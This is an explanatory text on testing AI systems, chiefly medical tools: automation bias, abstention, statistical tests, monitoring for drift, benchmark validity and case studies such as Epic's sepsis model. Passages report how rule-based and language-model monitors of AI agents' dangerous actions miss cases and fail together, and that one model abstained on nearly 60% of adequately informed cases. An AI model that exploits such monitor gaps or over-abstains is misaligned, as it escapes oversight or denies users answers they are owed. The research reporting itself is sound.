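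Allowing a model to abstain may not stop it from answering when it has too little information, and can lead it to abstain when it has enough. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases, some of which experts judged to contain too little information for a diagnosis. Even when told they could abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of those cases. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed them less often, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information.

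A comparison can also overstate a control's benefit by leaving out the cases where it didn't work. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval, which lets a language model look up documents before answering. Five models answered the same 2,207 dermatology questions with and without it. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.5% for the weakest model, Gemma 3, but only from 92.7% to 93.0% for GPT-5. However, the test included only questions for which the retrieval system rated the evidence it found as sufficient, 45% of the original 4,855. The results therefore do not show how retrieval affects answers when the search fails. The skin-lesion team avoids this problem by counting all 10,000 photographs.

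### Comparing controls on the same cases

Running both versions on the same photographs makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the current version had missed 10 melanomas in one set of 200, and the version with the lower cut-off had missed 5 in a different set of 200. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large in that direction would still occur by chance about 15% of the time, because one set might be harder.

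With the same photographs, the team can ignore the melanomas on which both versions give the same answer. Let b be the number of misses that the control repairs and c the number it adds. If the control made no real difference, each changed case would be equally likely to be a repair or a new miss, like a coin toss. The chance of at least b repairs would then be

p = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × (1/2)ⁿ, for k from b to n, where n = b + c

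This is the one-sided exact McNemar test. Five repairs and no new misses give p = (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.031, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Lowering the cut-off can only change "do not refer" to "refer", so it could never have added a miss, which makes this result less impressive than it looks. How many misses it repairs remains uncertain, since five out of ten gives a 95% range of 19% to 81%. The test is more informative for the "undecided" answer, because the dermatologist could have rejected a melanoma that the tool would have referred. The "undecided" answer repaired four misses and added none, which gives p = 0.0625.

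One control's p-value is therefore below 0.05 and the other's is above it, but this does not show that the first control is better. The two differ on a single melanoma, and comparing them directly gives p = 0.5. The 200 melanomas were enough to check the sensitivity threshold of 0.90 but far too few to rank the controls by sensitivity. If the controls differed on one melanoma in 200, always in the same direction, the team would need more than 1,300 melanomas for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference in wrong referrals is large enough for the team to choose on that basis instead.

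The test plan should also name the version of the test, because different versions can give different results. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how several versions behave in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but its highest rate was 3.7%, so it misses real differences more often than it needs to. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios, though this isn't guaranteed in general. For the four repairs, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625 and the mid-p version gives 0.031.

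### Confirming the chosen control on new cases

The company chooses the "undecided" answer. It should expect more than six misses on new photographs, because it chose both this control and the range of scores that counts as undecided after seeing their results on these photographs.

Suppose the team tried eight ranges, each with a true repair rate of only two misses in ten. If their results were independent, at least one range would repair four or more in 64% of such searches. Results on the same photographs are not independent, so the actual percentage would be lower, but the bias would remain.

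The bias is greater when developers write a control to fix particular failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a rule-based check on the actions of AI agents. The check missed 6% of the dangerous actions in a collection its developers had used to patch it, but 53% of those in an outside collection. Part of that gap arose because the outside collection covered subjects the rules did not target.

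The final test therefore needs unseen photographs and the complete system, including the dermatologist. A melanoma counts as found if either the tool or the dermatologist refers the patient.

### Controls that fail together

Companies often use several controls, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the controls fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail together 10% of the time.

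Two controls that work in different ways may protect better than two similar ones. Yang found that two language models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions alone and 5.2% when used together. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed only 1.1% together. A rule-based check and a language model missed 1.3% together, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so they may not be better backups for each other.

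In the skin-lesion example, the tool misses 5% of melanomas and general practitioners on their own miss 20%. If these errors were independent, the tool and the doctor would both miss two of the 200 melanomas. But melanomas with little pigment are hard for both the tool and doctors to recognize, so the number could be as high as ten. The company can measure the overlap by showing the ten melanomas the tool missed, mixed with other cases, to doctors who have not seen the tool's answers.

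Tests on fixed cases also reveal little about how well a safeguard works against people who adapt to it.

### Human review as a control

Doctors who would recognise a melanoma on their own may still not refer it if the tool's output is "do not refer". This tendency to follow wrong automated advice is called automation bias. A company that relies on doctors to catch the tool's errors therefore has to test the doctors while they are using the tool.

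*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group of 22 got the original advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the advice. Expert reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, gave the first group an average score of 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% range of 8 to 20.

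Those averages include the three cases with correct advice, so the loss on the other three may have been about twice as large. Training didn't prevent the problem, but the trial does not show whether it helped, because everyone had taken the course. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Other studies of doctors who use AI have found very different rates of error:

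- In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, 12 dermatologists classified images of melanomas and moles. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 59% to 75% and their specificity hardly changed. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time.
- The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a harsher test with 27 radiologists. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.
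- In a randomised trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 readings, a pathologist's accuracy suffered because they adopted the AI's error.
- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias among pathologists in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, though there were few cases to judge from.

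These figures count different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. They also show that the skin-lesion company cannot assume another product's rate applies to its own. Without the tool, general practitioners might refer five of the ten melanomas that it misses. If they deferred to wrong advice as often as the 12 dermatologists did, they would fail to refer about two of those five.

The company also has to decide how often the tool should be wrong in its trial. In practice, the tool misses about one melanoma per 1,000 photographs, so at that rate a trial would need about 100,000 readings to observe 100 misses. Researchers therefore add errors, but doctors who see many errors may become more suspicious of the tool than they would be at work, so the trial could underestimate automation bias.

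### Testing an "undecided" answer with doctors

Teams often estimate the effect of an "undecided" answer without running a new experiment. Wherever the system abstains, they substitute diagnoses that doctors made earlier without AI. This assumes that doctors who know an AI has abstained diagnose as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems, who could have any combination of three diseases. They first treated three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 of them to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to use a version that withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. When this version withheld a prediction, it told the clinician that it was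 deferring to them.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease. The first comparison is weaker than the second because everyone did the cases without AI first. The finding may also not apply well to the skin-lesion tool, which passes the whole decision to a dermatologist. But missing a case is the dangerous error there too, so the dermatologist has to read the photographs the tool leaves undecided with the message they would see in practice.

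It is unclear whether the dermatologist should also see the tool's score. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, but by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. The model was wrong on 76 of the questions, and those were the ones where people most needed help. The company could test whether seeing the score helps by randomly assigning dermatologists to see it or not.

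An "undecided" answer might also change how doctors treat the tool's other answers. In a preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions, described in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people who considered themselves experts accepted more of an AI's advice when it sometimes abstained, whereas others tended to accept less. General practitioners may not react the same way, but a test of only the 500 undecided photographs would miss any such effect on the other 9,500.

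### Testing aids for the reviewer

Companies can also give reviewers aids for spotting errors, and these need the same comparison of results with and without them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

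The result is promising, but the aid may work less well on natural errors. The researchers had planted the mistakes, so the three other models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes a mistake by itself, other models often make the same one, and the traffic light could then be green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which helped. Its p-value of 0.016 is above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new causal claims.

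Some aids make errors harder to spot. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 randomised study in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* gives the reduction as 11.3%.

Citations can have a similar problem. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support the model, but in only two of the 25 where none did.

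The study was not randomised, and some of the overall gain may have come from a second look at the question. The citation result is also based on small numbers. Still, retrieval had improved the models' own accuracy on the benchmark, and a test without doctors would have missed this new way for a wrong answer to get through.

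## Confirming consistent performance in the intended use

The skin-lesion company now has a finished version of its tool, which sends photographs it does not classify to a dermatologist. Under Article 9(6) of the AI Act, testing must ensure that the tool performs "consistently", which the article does not define. The word could mean that the tool gives the same answer to the same input, that it works about equally well for different patients and clinics, or that it will work as well next year as it does now. A tool can be consistent in one of these ways and not in the others, so each needs its own test.

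### The same answer to the same input

An average success rate of 95% can arise in very different ways. If every run succeeds with probability 0.95, whatever the task, five runs in a row all succeed

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of the time. If the system instead always fails on a fixed 5% of tasks and never on the others, the figure is 95%. More generally, if task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the share of tasks that succeed k times in a row is the average of pᵢᵏ. For five runs and an average of 95%, that share can be anywhere from 77% to 95%.

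The team can tell random failures from fixed ones by running each test case twice. At a 95% success rate, the two runs disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases if failures are purely random, and on none if they are fixed. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Taking the majority answer of three independent runs raises the success rate from 95% to 99.3% if failures are random, but does nothing for fixed failures.

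The skin-lesion tool always gives the same answer for the same file. But a doctor who photographs a lesion again creates a slightly different file, and the answer may change. The company therefore takes two photographs, a minute apart, of each of 300 lesions. If the two answers differ for at most eight lesions, the company has shown with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such pairs disagree. A tool that never referred anyone would also pass this test, so the test only supplements the sensitivity and specificity criteria.

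### Similar performance across patients and clinics

The company already requires the tool to reach a threshold on both recent and older phones. It could also limit the gap between the two results, to catch large differences that the thresholds allow. If the tool found 99% of melanomas on recent phones and 91% on older ones, both figures would be above 90%, but the tool would miss melanomas nine times as often on older phones.

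Teams sometimes check for a performance gap between two groups by testing whether the difference is statistically significant. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so this check is easier to pass with less data. Suppose a tool finds 95 of 100 melanomas at each of two clinics. The measured difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points in either direction. A better criterion requires the whole interval to fall within a limit fixed beforehand, such as 5 points either way. The tool would fail with 100 melanomas per clinic but pass with 200 at the same rates, because the interval would narrow to about 4 points either way.

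### Stable performance over time

Before release, the company can test the tool on photographs taken later than any in the training data and compare the results month by month. This shows whether performance has been stable so far. Next year's photographs may be different, so the company also has to plan to keep checking the tool once it is in use.

The company should check for input drift, a change over time in the inputs that a system receives. For example, a new phone might smooth skin texture, or a clinic might start photographing older patients. The company can often detect drift without knowing any diagnoses. In development, the tool returned "undecided" for 5% of photographs, so the company expects about 100 undecided results in a month with 2,000 photographs. If there are 160, something has probably changed.

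The alarm needs a wide margin because each monthly check is another chance of a false alarm. An alarm set to go off above 130 undecided answers would rarely do so by chance. But the tool could start missing more melanomas while the share of undecided answers stayed the same, so the company also needs some cases with confirmed diagnoses.

Google's screening tool for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, is a good example of such sampling. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists graded a random sample of the tool's photographs about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. Among photographs clear enough to grade, the tool's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%.

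These figures combine all the quarters, so they are better evidence of good average performance than of stability. The sample included 146 severe cases, or about eight per quarter. Even if the tool had found all eight in a given quarter, the lower confidence bound on its sensitivity for that quarter would have been only 69%, so a sudden, moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

Users' behaviour may also change. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, warns that over-reliance on a device may develop gradually and go unnoticed in testing or early use. Doctors might therefore catch most of a tool's errors in a trial during its first month, but far fewer two years later.

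### Why models with equal scores can behave differently

Two models can have the same score on data kept out of training and still perform very differently in a new clinic. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute this to "underspecified" training, meaning training that can produce many different models with about equally good scores. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which model the developer gets.

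Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak under the first pair and less than 5% under the second.

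D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 models to predict a person's eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants tend to occur together, so each model used a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable variants. The models performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but varied much more on people the researchers classed as "non-British". A model's rank in the British test only weakly predicted its rank in the non-British test (the correlation was 0.135). The selection made by a standard method did slightly better than the rest on the British data, but no better on the non-British data.

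Underspecification differs from the problem of misleading cues in training data, such as the rulers beside melanomas. A model needs such a cue to get the best score on the original data, so every well-trained version will tend to rely on it. With underspecification, some versions may work well in new conditions, but the original test can't show which ones.

The skin-lesion company can look for the problem by training ten versions that differ only in their random starting values. If all ten find about 95% of melanomas on familiar phones but between 80% and 95% on a new one, the training has not determined how the tool will handle new phones. The company could then choose a version that does well on new phones and confirm the choice on unseen cases. A pass applies only to the version tested, not to others trained with the same code and data.

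A more accurate model may reduce the problem. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), versions of a larger image classifier agreed with each other more than versions of a smaller one when the larger classifier was also more accurate. When it wasn't, size made little difference. This result is for familiar data, so the company would still have to test new conditions directly.

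### Study designs

A team can test a finished system in several ways, with increasing cost and realism:

| Design | What it can show for the skin-lesion tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Performance on new patients from the same clinics | Performance in other clinics |
| Data from a new site | Whether performance carries over to that site | Problems in day-to-day use |
| Silent running, where the tool works beside the existing process but doctors don't see its answers | Performance on every photograph that doctors take, including the bad ones | How doctors respond to the answers |
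| Trial with real users | Whether doctors can use the tool properly and act on its answers | How the same patients would have fared without it |
| Randomised trial | Whether using the tool leads to better or worse results than the existing process | Other populations, later versions and very rare harms |

An AI system can perform surprisingly poorly at a new site. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several eye-screening products in India. Their sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% and their specificity from 14% to 96%. The product with the best specificity found only 68% of cases.

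Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, tells health services to test AI systems on their own data. It warns that a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, does not guarantee good performance with a particular hospital's patients and equipment. A hospital can do less testing if a similar hospital with the same equipment has already tested the system, but should do more if the system will work with little supervision.

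During silent running, hiding the tool's answer could harm a patient if the tool flags a melanoma that the doctor has decided not to refer. The company could have a dermatologist promptly review every such disagreement and contact patients who need care.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

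In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

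Part of the gap came from different definitions. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing records to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. The difference between the two AUCs therefore doesn't measure how much performance fell between hospitals. The Michigan figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants early warnings, because an alert about a patient already receiving treatment adds little.

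Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, with the old version running silently beside it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

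The new version is better, but its performance still varies between sites. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected or get far too many alerts. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case that began within the next four hours.

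The 60% also depends on which patients the study counted. On Epic's advice, it left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the model's predictions, but a hospital that wants to know how many sepsis cases the model will catch should include them.

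Clinicians saw the new version's alerts, which could have made it look more accurate. The study's definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help a doubtful case meet the definition. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which is reassuring. Wong and colleagues wrote that it would have been ideal to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

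### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

The eye-screening tool had a different problem when Google first tried it in Thai clinics. Nurses there photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes and sent the images to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The tool could in principle give a result within ten minutes, and it had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, and found that the tool's requirements for image quality conflicted with conditions in the clinics. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses often took photographs in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist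 at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

The tool's accuracy held up well in a later Thai study of 7,651 patients at nine clinics, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). The tool detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its images, and specificity was about 95% for both. These figures measure only accuracy, and a clinic can still struggle to use an accurate tool.

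Rejected photographs remained a problem in India. In the sample that Brant and colleagues studied, the tool judged 21% of photographs too poor to grade, while specialists judged 13% too poor. For patients over 60, the tool rejected 32%. The programme referred patients with rejected photographs, so a rejection did not in itself mean missed disease, but it did require extra visits, and a patient who can't make the journey gets no diagnosis. An acceptance test should therefore have a limit on rejected photographs as well as a sensitivity threshold for the rest.

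Chatbots can also do worse with real users than in tests without them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers asked the questions, the way they wrote their prompts made the results worse than with a Google search.

### Real-world testing under Article 60

A provider may need to test a system on real people before selling it. Article 60 of the AI Act sets conditions for doing this outside a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that an authority supervises. The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority and get it approved. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six.

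Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either fix the problem immediately or suspend or end the test. Medical devices also have their own EU rules on clinical investigations.

Six months could be enough to collect the photographs for the skin-lesion tool. If 50 practices each photograph ten lesions a week, they will have the 8,950 needed for the sensitivity test in 18 weeks. Finding out which unreferred patients had melanoma could take much longer. A "do not refer" answer is hard to reverse once the patient has gone home, so the company could have a dermatologist read every photograph during the test. Specialists checked every image in the 2022 Thai study for the same reason.

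Article 60 protects participants but doesn't prescribe a comparison group or a number of cases. A test could meet all the article's conditions and still be too small to show whether the tool works.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for an AI system in its intended use may come from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

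*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

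The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.20. The results were:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
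| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method passed. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes 1. The method also passed only narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and by a standard approximation, two more in the AI group would have raised the upper end of the range above the limit of 1.20.

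This was a demanding test because interval cancers are rare, so a trial of this size would have passed only about one time in four even if the two methods had been equally good. The 20% margin is still a value judgement that up to 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women would be acceptable in return for the method's benefits. One benefit was that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

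Interval cancers were a good choice for the main measure. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anyone, but it would not reduce interval cancers. The expert panel noted that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it took as a sign of real benefit. Interval cancers are still a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to count.

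The result may not hold in other screening programmes. Some countries have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI would not save a second reading there. The women's ages, the time between screenings and the X-ray machines may also differ.

It also applies to one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with version 2.1 on 117,709 past screenings in Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

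Although the average was similar, many individual scores changed. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score with the new version and 24 lost it. Version 2.1 also gave the top score to 5% more screenings, so more mammograms would need two readers under the MASAI method. It is probably at least as good overall, but the Norwegian study used past images and could not show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result appeared. A long trial can therefore confirm the performance of a version that hospitals are already replacing, and how much to retest after an update is a separate decision.

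### Recalls and missing clinical validation

Few AI devices have evidence as strong as this. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. There were 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and about 43% came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation (tests of performance on patients or their data).

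This association doesn't prove that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be more widely used, which gives people more chances to notice faults.

An invented example shows how wide use could produce the association by itself. Suppose that 10% of widely used devices and 2% of little-used ones are recalled, whether or not they have been validated. If 400 of 500 unvalidated devices and 100 of 500 validated devices are widely used, the expected number of recalled devices is 42 in the unvalidated group and 18 in the validated group.

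The public record is also incomplete, because a company may have validated a device without reporting it. Some recalls are for faults, such as software crashes, that a study of diagnostic accuracy might not reveal. Comparing devices of the same type, age and level of use would give better evidence. Still, the many early recalls suggest that some faults were present at release, and more realistic testing might have found them.

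## Testing general-purpose models

The skin-lesion tool receives one kind of input and gives one of three answers, so its makers can describe the conditions of use, test it on a sample of cases and count the errors. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, can't describe the conditions of use in this way. People use the model to write code, summarise contracts and get advice on whether to leave their jobs, and the developer discovers many uses only after release.

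Without an intended use, testers have no agreed source of cases to sample at random, so a confidence bound is a poor guide to how the model will perform in real use. A developer can sample past conversations, but the mix changes as people find new uses. In a 2025 statement copied on Longterm Wiki, ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default couldn't capture every preference.

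Many outputs are also hard to mark. No test shows whether career advice is right in the way that a tissue examination shows whether a lesion is a melanoma. Experts can mark the answers, but a high rate of agreement between them may mean little. If two experts each judge 10 of 100 answers to be harmful but choose entirely different ones, they still agree on 80% of the answers.

The marking method can affect a model's score even when every question has one correct option. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how testers can either compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options or extract its choice from a written reply. A model that gives the right option the highest probability but words its reply in an unexpected way may get the mark only if testers compare probabilities, so the criterion has to specify the method.

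### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Developers often test general-purpose models on benchmarks with broad names, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". A benchmark has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if its scores are good evidence about the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness in at least one area.

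About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Two developers could both require a score of 90% for "harmlessness" and still have very different requirements because they used different benchmarks.

The choice of questions was often weak too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied at least partly on material that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score is poor evidence that a model can solve similar problems with larger numbers.

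Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A buyer using one of the other benchmarks in an acceptance test would have to calculate the confidence bound separately.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of word problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics. But the problems also test reading comprehension, and a good score is much weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general. The researchers recommend measuring component skills such as reading comprehension separately.

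The review has limits. Two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes tests that companies run internally and never submit to a conference, including many they use to decide whether a model is ready for release.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two other ideas from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same quality give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different qualities do not. If models' scores on a "reasoning" benchmark correlated more strongly with their vocabulary scores than with their scores on other reasoning benchmarks, the benchmark would probably be misnamed.

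A benchmark can also become useless as a criterion when models improve. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Understanding AI records scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest that a model had learned the answer key, and a threshold of 95% would require a model to give some wrong answers.

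### Testing each application separately

The practical solution is to test a particular application of the model. Suppose the hypothetical skin-lesion company adds a language model that turns a doctor's notes into a referral letter. The same model can write poetry and computer code, but the company only needs to test the letters.

The company can now use the methods that worked for the lesion tool. It takes a random sample of notes from the practices that will use the product. A letter fails if it contains a medical fact that isn't in the notes, or if it omits the position of the lesion or a previous melanoma. If none of 299 letters fails, the company has shown with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of letters fail. A doctor marks all the letters, and a second doctor independently marks some of them to check that the rules are clear.

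The test has to cover the whole application, including the company's standing instructions to the model and any documents the model can look up. Passing a test on referral letters would be no evidence that the model can safely answer patients' questions.

This approach also fits the AI Act. Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, including those built on general-purpose models, and the Act has separate rules for the models themselves. The draft Annex 22 avoids the difficulty by excluding language models from critical uses.

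But a company can test an application this way only if it is narrow. People can ask a public chatbot almost anything, including how to do harm. As *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* points out, evaluations use predefined environments, while real use exposes a model to an unbounded range of situations and deliberate attacks. A chatbot's developer therefore has to choose what to test, and can leave out something important.

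### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

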